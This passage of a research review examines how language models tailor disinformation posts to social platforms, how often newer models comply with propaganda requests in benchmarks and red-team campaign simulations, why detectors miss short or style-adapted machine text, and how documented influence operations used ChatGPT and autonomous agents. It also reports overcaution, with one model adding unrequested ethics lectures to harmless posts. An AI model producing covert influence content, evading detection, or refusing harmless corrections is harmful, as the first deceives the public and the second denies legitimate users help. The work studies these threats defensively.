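| Mistral-Nemo | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.5% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| English texts | 75.6% | 83.5% |
| Hindi texts | 80.3% | 80.4% |

When requests named an audience, compliance rose by 4 percentage points overall. It rose for seven of the eight models and fell slightly for Llama. In Hindi, it barely changed. The personalized requests were again longer, so it is still unclear whether personalization or length caused the increase. The increase was also small compared with the differences between models, since Grok-2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more than 45 points apart.

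It is unclear whether naming a platform has a similar effect. Macko always named one in his requests, so he had no untailored requests to compare them with. Asking for a tweet is also much more ordinary than asking for an article aimed at right-wing pensioners, so it could affect a model's safeguards differently.

### What newer models do with real propaganda claims

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 newer models from eight companies. The benchmark draws on a system that monitors about a million items a week from news sites and social-media accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Software extracts claims from these items and removes duplicates. One language model rates how harmful each claim would be if many people believed it, and another checks it against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. Each week the researchers sample 50 high-harm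 claims, and they exclude from the scores any that the fact-check found to be true.

For each claim, each model receives four differently framed requests for content promoting it. None of the requests mentions disinformation or where the claim came from. Mistral Small 3.1, which was also one of PerQ's judges, then classifies each response. A model complies if its response repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse, for example by inventing a source, and doesn't comply if it refuses or removes most of what made the claim harmful.

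The judge's labels matched human labels on compliance in 92.3% of the human-checked responses, and on the exact category in 84.6%. These labels are better supported than PerQ's grades, though it is also easier to decide whether a post repeats a claim than how well it suits Telegram. The judge also doesn't appear to be biased towards its own family, Mistral's models, since they came last.

These are eight of the 17 models. The last column comes from a separate test with 50 harmless facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics:

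| Model | Complied | Made the claim worse | Wrote a usable post | Complied with harmless claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 19.1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 0.5% | 55.8% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 0.7% | 52.8% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.7% | 17.3% | 67.4% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 1.5% | 82.7% | 98% |
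| Gemma 4 31B | 78.3% | 9.5% | 85.1% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 62.2% | 99.9% | 96% |

Model size explains little of the variation in compliance, and the company that trained the model matters much more. Mistral's 3-billion-parameter model complied almost as often as its 14-billion-parameter one. Gemma 4, from the same family as the models that tailored best in Macko's study, complied with more than three-quarters of the requests.

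GPT-5.6 Sol shows why counting only refusals would be misleading. It wrote a post every time, but it toned the claim down in 35.4% of cases and never made a claim worse. It pointed out that the claim was false or doubtful in 62.5% of its responses, compared with only 3.7% for Ministral 14B.

A model can score low for reasons other than good judgment. Claude Haiku 4.5 often added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics even to harmless facts, so part of its resistance is general caution about political posts. Censorship may lower the scores of some Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about harmless claims but only 18% of requests about well-supported claims critical of China. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of 200 requests about such critical claims before the model could respond.

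Quelle and colleagues tested only English and expect compliance to be higher in other languages. The refusal rates Macko reports are consistent with this. The results for the newest models come from about a week of data, and developers keep changing their models and filters, so the exact figures will go out of date.

The judge in InfoOps Bench decides whether a response contains text that someone could post on social media. It does not score how well the text fits a platform, so a stiff press release would pass. The benchmark's compliance rates can't be combined with Macko's fit scores to estimate how many well-tailored posts a model would supply, because the two studies used different models and requests.

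### Simulated campaigns

Developers also test whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself, which takes much more than writing posts. Anthropic first ran such a test before launching Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Its latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were on, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks.

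Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes a harder version. The model works in a simulation of several social-media platforms, where it has to obtain accounts, publish posts and track the results for several weeks while the simulated platforms ban accounts and limit activity. In one scenario the goal is to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and in the other it is to inflame social divisions. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty. It reports the median score at the hardest level, out of 32, for versions of its models with reduced harmlessness training:

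| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would still need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign, despite these seemingly high marks. The fully trained versions refused to take part.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places the version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards in the test range linked to one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. By September, models scored so high that the test was barely useful for comparing them, and the people they try to influence in it are simulated.

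The published scores cover the campaign as a whole, with no separate score for platform fit. A model could presumably lose points for posting the same text on every platform, or make up for dull posts by managing its accounts well.

Anthropic also tests refusals in conversation, and its results seem to conflict with those from InfoOps Bench. Opus 5 refused all 300 harmful election requests in one Anthropic set but complied with 13.2% of the requests in InfoOps Bench. This is probably because Anthropic's requests clearly violate its rules, while a request to post about a claim in the news can look innocent to a model that doesn't know who is spreading the claim. In 120 longer conversations, where simulated users gradually pushed for more, Opus 5 responded appropriately 91% of the time. One scenario involved turning invented election claims into viral content, a task similar to tailoring posts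 for a platform.

### Corrections and health messages

The same skill is useful to people who want to correct false claims. Suppose a health department has closed a lake because of toxic algae, and a rumour spreads that it has reopened. On X, the department could post: "The lake is still closed. The 'all clear' going round isn't from us. Next test: Thursday." Its Telegram channel has room for the test results and a list of symptoms. For Signal groups, it could suggest a line that residents might actually send: "Keep the dog out of the lake till Thursday at least, it's still toxic."

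Macko included texts against false claims partly to study this kind of use. These texts fit their platform slightly better than texts supporting the claims, and the models refused fewer requests for them. But so many of them ended up supporting the claim that the department would have to read every draft before posting it, at least with models of that generation.

Research on tailored corrections mostly adapts them to the reader. Macko cites *Contextualized Counterspeech* by Cima and colleagues (2025), which found personalized replies to online hate more fitting and persuasive than generic ones, and Barman (2025), which found personalized warnings about misinformation more effective. Leite and colleagues describe a system by Proma and colleagues (2025) that takes facts from trusted news sources and adapts a correction to the reader's background and personality. The experiment with donation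 appeals described earlier found no benefit from personalization, so the gains may depend on the task. These studies don't show that adapting a correction to a platform makes people more likely to believe it, but a notice that is too long for X or too formal for a family chat will probably reach fewer people.

Safeguards can also get in the way of harmless posts. A correction usually has to mention the false claim, so a cautious model may respond with a lecture. The measured size of the problem depends on how researchers count it. Claude Opus 5 refused only 0.17% of harmless election requests in Anthropic's test, but it complied for just 70% of harmless political claims in InfoOps Bench, partly because the benchmark doesn't count watered-down posts as compliant.

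Language could be a bigger obstacle. Estonian texts had the lowest average fit in Macko's study, at 0.60 out of 3, so a health department in Tallinn would have got much less help from these models than one in London.

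## Whether tailored text is harder to recognise as machine-written

Macko also ran text detectors on the posts from his January 2026 study. They flagged well-adapted posts less often than poorly adapted ones, but the posts also differed in length, in language and in which model wrote them, so adaptation may not be the reason. Detectors have trouble with social-media posts whether or not they are tailored.

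### Why short posts are hard to classify

Many detectors run a language model over a text and measure how predictable each token is (a token is a word or part of one). Machine-written text tends to be more predictable, so the detector averages these measurements and compares the result with a threshold. A short post such as "Library open Sundays now, finally!!" has fewer than a dozen tokens, so one odd word can change its average a lot. The chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so a text must be four times as long to halve it.

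A threshold that works for long texts can therefore fail on short ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out by how much. If human texts have the same average score at every length, the false positive rate for a text of n tokens is

1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

Here n₀ is the length of the texts used to set the threshold, z is the number of standard deviations between the human average at that length and the threshold above it, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. A false positive rate of 1% corresponds to a z of 2.33. For a text a quarter as long, the square root halves that value to about 1.16, and the false positive rate rises to 12.2%.

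Real detectors behaved much as the theory predicts. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, wrongly flagged 29.4% of 10-token human texts when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of 200-token ones. A simpler detector flagged only 1.0% of the short human texts, because its scores for human text fall as texts get shorter, but it also missed more machine text.

A separate threshold for each length solves the first problem and keeps the false positive rate near 5%. But Binoculars still misses most short machine-written texts:

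| Length in tokens | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written texts flagged | 10.5% | 13.0% | 15.7% | 21.6% | 29.3% | 59.1% |

At 10 tokens, the detector is only slightly better than flagging texts at random, which would catch 5%. A full-length English post on X probably has 60 or 70 tokens. Janga and Zhan used passages from Wikipedia, news articles and product reviews, cut to length, so these figures mostly reflect the effect of short length. Posts also contain slang, misspellings and emojis, which are less common in most detectors' training data.

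### How well detectors do on posts

*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) is the first large multilingual benchmark for detecting machine-written social-media posts. It has 472,097 texts in 22 languages. People wrote roughly 58,000 of them on Telegram, Twitter, WhatsApp, Discord and Gab, and seven language models produced the rest by paraphrasing those posts three times.

The researchers compared detectors by AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on part of the benchmark reached 0.95 to 0.98 on the rest, but none of the ten ready-made detectors scored above 0.76.

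The high scores depended heavily on how similar the training and test texts were. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had two open-weight models imitate real users in 36 Reddit and Telegram communities. They trained new detectors on the results and tested old and new ones on single messages. They also used a set of tweets from AI-run accounts that had given themselves away:

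| Detector (AUC) | MultiSocial | Imitated users | Tweets from real AI accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Trained on MultiSocial | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Trained on imitated users | – | 0.97 | 0.71 |

Each trained detector did very well on its own kind of text and much worse on the real accounts. Length mattered here too, with the detector trained on MultiSocial reaching an AUC of 0.63 for messages of up to 50 characters and 0.79 for those over 150. Averaging scores across all of an account's messages helped a great deal, raising the best detector's AUC on the real accounts to 0.99. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that accounts that expose themselves are easier to spot than others.

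Commercial detectors are considerably better than open-source ones. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram, a commercial detector, had error rates near zero, while an open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. The Decoder reports that Pangram's error rates mostly stayed below 1% even on short texts, but that two other commercial products struggled with very short samples. The texts included restaurant reviews and résumés, which differ from social-media posts. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that Pangram works best on complete sentences and more than 100 words. An ordinary post on X has about half that many. The detector used in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) couldn't reliably recognise machine-written Reddit comments, and some posts were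 too short for it to score.

### Detection falls as the fit score rises

Macko used three detectors, all language models trained further to recognise machine-written text in many languages. He first checked them on a mixed collection of human and machine texts, where their AUCs were between 0.88 and 0.89. Binoculars and a similar statistical detector, Fast-DetectGPT, had AUCs of only 0.54 and 0.52 on the same collection, so he included them just for reference.

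On average, the three detectors flagged 77% of the 17,280 texts as machine-written. That figure includes refusals and garbled texts, which can distort the comparison between fit and detection because they are bad posts and may be unusually easy or hard to detect. Once Macko removed them, the average true positive rate was 0.93 for texts with a fit score of 0 and 0.67 for those with a score of 3. He describes the fall across the scale as consistent and significant.

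A detector misses about 70 of every 1,000 machine-written posts with no adaptation (a true positive rate of 0.93) and about 330 of every 1,000 well-adapted posts, nearly five times as many. The second figure is based on fewer texts, because the judge models rarely gave a score of 3. Many of those texts probably came from the two Gemma-3 models, which scored highest.

The platform named in the request made much less difference. The detectors flagged 77.7% of the texts for Mastodon, 77.5% of those for Telegram and 74.7% of those for X, this time with refusals and noise included. Macko attributes the lower rate on X to its stricter length limit. The rates varied more by topic than by platform, from 74% to 80% across the six false claims.

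### Whether fit is the cause

Macko chose the platform, language and model for every text, but the fit score was an outcome, so whatever raised it may also have made the text harder to detect.

The generating model is the most obvious candidate. In English, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-27B had similar mean personalization scores (2.58 and 2.50, averaged over platform and group fit), but the detectors flagged 62% of the smaller model's texts and only 37% of the larger one's. The gap was wider between two Qwen3 models that scored 2.01 and 2.06, with 88% of the smaller model's texts flagged and 47% of the larger one's. Trokhymovych and colleagues also found the larger of their two models harder to detect. The detector trained on MultiSocial had an AUC of 0.81 on the smaller model's messages and 0.60 on the larger one's.

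Across all 16 models in English, the correlation between mean personalization score and true positive rate is about −0.65. Models that tailor text well therefore tend to be harder to detect, but there are many exceptions. A capable model might be good at both tailoring text and producing text that is hard to detect, without one causing the other.

A mixture of models could even produce the whole result. Suppose detectors flag 95% of model A's texts and 55% of model B's, however well the texts fit the platform. If model A wrote 95% of the texts that scored 0 but only 30% of those that scored 3, the detection rates would be 93% and 67%, the same figures that Macko reports. The real models' average rates ranged from 56% to 96%, so the example isn't far-fetched. The overall rates can't rule out this explanation, though the example doesn't prove it.

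Detection also varied by language. Gemma-3-27B had the same mean score in Croatian and Hungarian, 2.08, but the detectors flagged 58% of its Croatian texts and 71% of its Hungarian ones. Ukrainian texts were the hardest to detect on average, although their scores were below average. These gaps may come from the languages the detectors were trained on. *CEAID* (Macko and Kopal, 2025) reports that detectors trained only on Croatian had an average AUC of 0.97 on Croatian but 0.86 on Slovenian. Detectors trained on German, Hungarian and Polish reached 0.95 on Slovenian.

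The effect of length is harder to assess. Short texts are difficult to detect, and a text that keeps to the limit on X should also get a better grade. But the models that wrote the shortest texts weren't always the hardest to detect. The detectors flagged 90% of the texts by Llama-3.3-70B, which averaged 115 words, and 56% of those by Gemma-3-27B, which averaged 238. Length could still affect detection among texts from the same model. The average text in the study had about 244 words, so these detection rates may be too high for posts of ordinary length.

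Disclaimers may also contribute. Macko removed refusals and noise but doesn't mention removing texts with an added warning, which made up 28% of the English texts. A line advising readers to consult a doctor is typical of chatbots and out of place in a tweet, so it could lower the fit score and make the text easier to detect.

The study's results for groups are mixed, which is a reason for caution. The detectors flagged 72% of texts that were well adapted to a group and 80% of those that weren't, which looks like a smaller version of the platform result. But naming a group in the request did not lower detection. The rate was 75% when the request named no group, 76% for city dwellers and 78% for European conservatives. Noise may explain part of this, because these last three figures include garbled texts, and the conservative ones had the most. The same check isn't possible for platform fit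 because every request named a platform.

### A comparison that would isolate fit

A better experiment would vary only how well the text fits the platform. Researchers could start with harmless messages, such as "The swimming pool reopens on Monday", and have one model write each as a plain notice and as a post for X, in the same language and at nearly the same length. Regular X users would then grade both versions for fit without knowing which was which. If the post fit no better than the notice, that pair would show only that the model had failed to tailor it.

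The result would depend on the pairs in which the detector flags only one version. Suppose that, of 1,000 pairs, it flags both versions in 600, neither in 150, only the plain notice in 170 and only the tailored post in 80. The true positive rate is then 77% for plain notices and 68% for tailored posts. The model, language and length could not explain this 9-point difference, because they are the same for both versions.

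The experiment would be more informative if it also tested the messages rewritten in some other way, perhaps as radio announcements of the same length. If these were just as hard to detect as the posts for X, the cause would be rewriting in general, not platform fit. The experiment should also include posts written by people from the same messages, so that researchers could measure the false positive rate on text of the same length and style.

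Existing data may be enough to answer part of this question. Macko's study has 36 texts for each combination of model, language and platform. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring texts within each combination, and controlling for length, would remove the largest confounds without generating new texts. Topic could still confound the comparison, since a text about vaccines may differ from one about cannabis in both fit and detectability.

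### Imitated authors and models trained on tweets

Other studies of text adapted to a style also found lower detection rates. The false news articles by Zugecova and colleagues, discussed earlier, were detected less often when they were adapted to groups of readers. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on machine imitations of bloggers and of authors such as Jane Austen. Many became unreliable, and on the literary texts some tended to rate the human text as more machine-like than the imitation. At worst, Fast-DetectGPT did this nearly always, with an AUC as low as 0.09. The passages were up to 512 tokens long, which suggests that style can make detection harder even when a text isn't short.

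Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on ordinary AI text and on AI text that imitated particular authors. The detectors missed at most 0.7% of the ordinary text but did worse on the imitations, according to The Decoder.

*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025), the study closest to platform fit, compares tweets from ordinary models with tweets from versions fine-tuned on real tweets. For GPT-4o, fine-tuning cut the accuracy of a detector trained on the same kind of tweets it was tested on from 99.9% to 71.6%, and human readers' accuracy from 61% to 54%. Ready-made detectors performed close to chance on tweets from the fine-tuned models.

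These results also suggest that not every kind of fit has the same effect. When asked for a casual tweet on a topic, the ordinary GPT-4o used far more emojis and somewhat more hashtags than real users. Its tweets were closer to promotional fit than to typical fit, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, still correctly classified 94.5% of a balanced mix of these tweets and human ones. After the further training, the tweets were much more like real ones in length and emoji use, and GPTZero's accuracy dropped to about 50%. Typical fit may therefore matter more for detection. But the training changed the wording in many ways at once, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fit either. In the computational Turing test described earlier, replies that followed X's customs on hashtags and emojis could still be recognised from other features.

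### The missing false positive rate

Macko had no human posts written for the same platforms and topics, so he could measure how often the detectors flagged machine-written texts but not how often they would have flagged ordinary human posts.

He set each detector's threshold on the mixed collection, at the point where the gap between the true and false positive rates was largest. He does not report the false positive rate at that point. If the scores of human and machine texts formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.89 would imply a true positive rate of about 81% and a false positive rate of about 19%. The real curves are probably less regular, but this threshold is much looser than one a platform could use to accuse people of posting machine-written text.

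Even the drop from 0.93 to 0.67 is ambiguous without the false positive rate. Suppose the detectors flag 20% of formal human texts but only 3% of human posts in a platform's usual style. Under the same bell-curve assumption, catching 93% of machine texts at a 20% false positive rate and catching 67% at a 3% rate show the same ability to separate human from machine text. The threshold would be too strict for posts, and lowering it would recover most of the missed texts. But if the detectors also flag 20% of ordinary human posts, they are worse at recognising tailored text.

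False positive rates vary with the kind of text, so rates from other kinds are a poor substitute for rates measured on social-media posts. When Janga and Zhan set a threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on 50-token passages from three sources combined, one detector wrongly flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* lists false positive rates that the company measured itself, ranging from zero for film scripts to 0.23% for recipes.

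Researchers can use old posts to measure the false positive rate. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used web pages from before 2022, when AI-generated text was rare, to estimate false positives separately by language, length and type of site. Researchers could do the same with old tweets and public Telegram posts, although the way people write posts has changed since then. For Signal, they would need volunteers to supply old messages.

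Such a test also needs many posts. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human-written texts from before 2022, but only 50 of these were Reddit posts. A detector with a false positive rate of nearly 6% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 50 human posts.

### What a flag is worth

As in the earlier example of 1,000 posts, a flag means less when machine-written posts are rare. If p is the share of posts that are machine-written, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then the share of flagged posts that really are machine-written is

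p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

The table below applies this formula under the following assumptions:

- **Share of machine-written posts:** 2.5% or 18%. The first is an estimate for Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024, cited in *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). The second is the share of posts that GPTZero's scanning tool has flagged since mid-July 2026, which Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, puts at just over 18%. It isn't a random sample of social media, and some of the flags may be wrong.
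- **True positive rate:** 93% or 67%, as if all the machine-written posts had a fit score of 0 or all had a 3.
- **False positive rate:** 19% from the bell-curve estimate, 5% and 1% as round numbers, and 0.01%, which is Pangram's own figure for questions and answers on social media.

| False positive rate | 2.5% machine-written, fit 0 | 2.5% machine-written, fit 3 | 18% machine-written, fit 0 | 18% machine-written, fit 3 |
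|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 11% | 8% | 52% | 44% |
| 5% | 32% | 26% | 80% | 75% |
| 1% | 70% | 63% | 95% | 94% |
| 0.01% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

For example, 100,000 posts at the lower share include 2,500 machine-written ones. If these all have a fit score of 0, a detector catches 2,325 of them. With a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags 4,875 human posts, so only about a third of the posts it flags are machine-written. If the machine-written posts all score 3, it catches 1,675 of them, and the proportion falls to about a quarter.

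The reliability of a flag depends far more on the false positive rate than on the fit score, and nobody has measured that rate for these detectors on ordinary posts. Fit mainly affects how many machine-written posts go undetected. The rows are also simplified, because they hold the true positive rate fixed, while a stricter threshold would lower it along with the false positive rate.

If 20 of the 2,500 machine-written posts came from a covert campaign, a perfect detector would flag all 2,500, and an investigator would still have to find those 20 by other means.

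## What documented influence operations have done with AI

The company that runs a language model can find a covert campaign without a text detector, because it has the operators' requests. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes several campaigns that the company investigated by matching text from ChatGPT with posts online. Two more reports followed in August and October. But OpenAI sees little of what operators write with other tools, and it publishes only a few of their posts, so outsiders can't measure how well a whole campaign fits its platform.

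OpenAI rates a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A Category 3 campaign has spread to several communities on several platforms, and a Category 4 campaign has reached mainstream media.

### One batch of tweets, very different audiences

Rybar (Russian for "fisherman") is a Russian network on Telegram and X whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The February report describes a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, in a case OpenAI named Fish Food. The users wrote their prompts mostly in Russian and received text in Russian, English and Spanish, some of which appeared under the Rybar name. The main user also had ChatGPT write batches of short English comments. OpenAI found exact copies of many of these on X and Telegram, on accounts with no declared connection to Rybar, but couldn't establish how they got there.

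One request produced seven tweets, and six of them appeared on six different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views, by X's count, and was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably mattered more than the fact that a machine had written the tweets, and these figures support that. The most popular tweet had about 2,600 times as many views as the least popular, and its account had about 725 times as many followers, which leaves a factor of less than four for everything else. The tweets differed in wording, so better platform fit could explain some of that factor, but it can't be the main reason for the gap in views.

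On Telegram, four accounts posted comments from one batch, and two of the posts quoted the other two. In another case, three channels posted comments from one request, each with a link to the same article from REST Media, an outlet that researchers have connected to Rybar. OpenAI doesn't report whether the user asked for a different style on each platform. Short comments are normal on both platforms, so the operators may not have seen any need to vary the style.

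The same user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, including X and Telegram accounts, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. The user's most ambitious proposal for Africa had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. The plans included local agents and large public events, which a language model cannot supply.

### An invented institute and a dozen Telegram channels

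The campaign behind the fake International Burke Institute used more platforms. It used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute's articles on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some of the accounts carried the institute's name and logo, while others apparently posed as ordinary users but did little except share its articles. An ordinary user's account that does little else looks odd, however well each post suits the platform.

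OpenAI describes only one practice that resembles tailoring. On Substack, a newsletter platform, the operators also generated replies to real users' posts. These replies usually asked people to follow the institute's channel, a kind of request that raises a post's score on Macko and Pulver's scale. Most of the other adaptation consisted of telling ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that the operators were Russian.

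They were less careful elsewhere. One operator used ChatGPT to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of what the channels had been doing. One, American Observer, posed as a US outlet and promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". OpenAI doesn't say who wrote that line, but a current language model is unlikely to make that mistake. ChatGPT did write German posts for another channel, Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which routinely criticized Ukraine, the EU and the German government.

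The Telegram channels had the campaign's largest audiences, generally between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. Twelve channels of that size would total 120,000 to 240,000 subscriptions, though some people may follow several channels and some followers may be fake. Posts on the other platforms typically got few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

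OpenAI found this while investigating AI-generated social-media posts. The institute's website was also a weak point because it listed real people who could be asked about the institute. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026), they included at least three current and former experts from a well-known American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute.

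### Planted articles travelled further than posts

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) described a Russian operation in Latin America, Dark Clark, and an Iranian one, Bogus Bylines. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and those reports helped OpenAI catch them.

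The operators also generated fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. The operators ran a fake research centre too, but its local employees apparently believed the work was genuine and wrote much of its material themselves.

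The part of the campaign with the widest reach involved schools. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera. Because a politician had responded in public, OpenAI considered the campaign the widest-reaching operation it had come across, according to NPR. However, the operators are an unreliable source, because they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

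The Iranian operators did write for the public. They generated batches of comments in English and Persian, but these attracted few likes, views or replies. They had much more success with articles, placing nearly 100 in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026 under the names of seven invented journalists. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and help write the pitches to editors.

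This is the strongest sign in any of these cases that AI helped operators write what a particular audience expected, although that audience was editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the language sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to achieve this a few years ago. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. But one of the seven posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can sign up and posts appear without review.

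Two operations in the February report used Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets. One, which OpenAI called Trolling Stone, defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The other, No Bell, praised Russia and criticized the West in sub-Saharan Africa, often under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who doesn't seem to exist.

| Operation | Audience on social media | Outside news outlets | OpenAI's rating |
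|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Food | From 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch | No mainstream outlet seen amplifying it | Top of Category 3 |
| Burke Institute | Few views for most posts, but 10,000–20,000 followers per Telegram channel | None reported | Low Category 3 |
| Trolling Stone | A few hundred followers per Facebook page and single-digit engagement per post | Regional outlets in Argentina | Low Category 4 |
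| No Bell | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page and almost none for three others | News sites in Africa | Low Category 4 |

The ratings depend more on where a message spreads than on how many people see it. A campaign with an article on a regional Argentine news site ranks higher than one with a tweet that got 150,000 views, even though the tweet may well have had more readers.

Some ChatGPT users in the Trolling Stone operation asked for text that would meet Meta's guidelines. Following a platform's rules doesn't ensure that a comment fits its customs. For example, the operators complained about the Rudnev case under Rolling Stone Argentina's posts about music, and one Instagram user replied "eh????".

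OpenAI learned of No Bell through a lead from Meta. Some of the clues were public on Facebook, which displays a page's former names and sometimes the countries where its administrators are. One page about Kenya, for example, was originally named "Farmtown5", and a few of the supposedly African news outlets had administrators in Russia and Ukraine. The operators also tried to make their text look less machine-written by removing some of the punctuation, which left one published article garbled.

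### A campaign that went ahead after ChatGPT refused

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had started anyway.

The status report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which led OpenAI to posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site. In November, other accounts began posting the same memes with a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag. One YouTube channel posted the same video under both versions, so OpenAI suspects that the operators had corrected their wording.

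Almost nobody saw the posts that OpenAI found. No video on the YouTube channel had more than four views by late November, the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and tweets typically got no response. These figures are incomplete because, according to the user's report, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, and any popular posts on those accounts would have disappeared too.

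It's also unclear how much of this content AI produced. None of it appeared to come from ChatGPT, though one Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. OpenAI learned of the Takaichi campaign because one user wanted help with office paperwork. That user described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on its own computers, but OpenAI could confirm only parts of this.

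### Agents that ran the accounts themselves

Some operators have tried to automate more than the writing. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a case from June in which users who were probably in China generated posts against American data centers while posing as Americans from various backgrounds. This is closer to group personalization than to platform fit. The same users requested code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

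Other groups went further with AI agents, programs that use a language model to operate software and complete tasks by themselves. A *New York Times* investigation from September, republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), described four campaigns, one backed by the Chinese state, one backed by the Iranian state, and two that investigators traced to private companies in Israel. US officials and security researchers said the groups had built hundreds of agents on Chinese open-weight models. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, posted about politics and coordinated their messages.

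The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities. In comments, they spread popular memes and criticism of the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them, although a follower count doesn't measure how many people read the posts or changed their minds.

A US security official and the Israeli company IntelEye disagree about what the company's AI agents did. The official said that the agents had created thousands of accounts, which commented on Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that the company had been doing defensive research and did not run influence campaigns. He said it bought 10,000 existing accounts, only about 1,000 of which worked, and that its agents weren't very successful at boosting engagement with their comments, according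 to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). If he is right, the agents did not create their own accounts, and the operation was less automated than the official's description suggests.

The published details don't show whether the agents wrote differently for TikTok than for X. Meta said in August that AI had become part of systems that can "produce, adapt, and distribute content" with little human involvement, but "adapt" could mean adapting to a platform, a language or an audience. The people who described the campaigns to the *Times* called them crude.

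Because the models were open-weight, the operators could keep their requests out of any developer's records. Technology companies, US intelligence and outside researchers still noticed and traced the campaigns, but they haven't publicly explained what revealed the accounts.

### More content, but not better content

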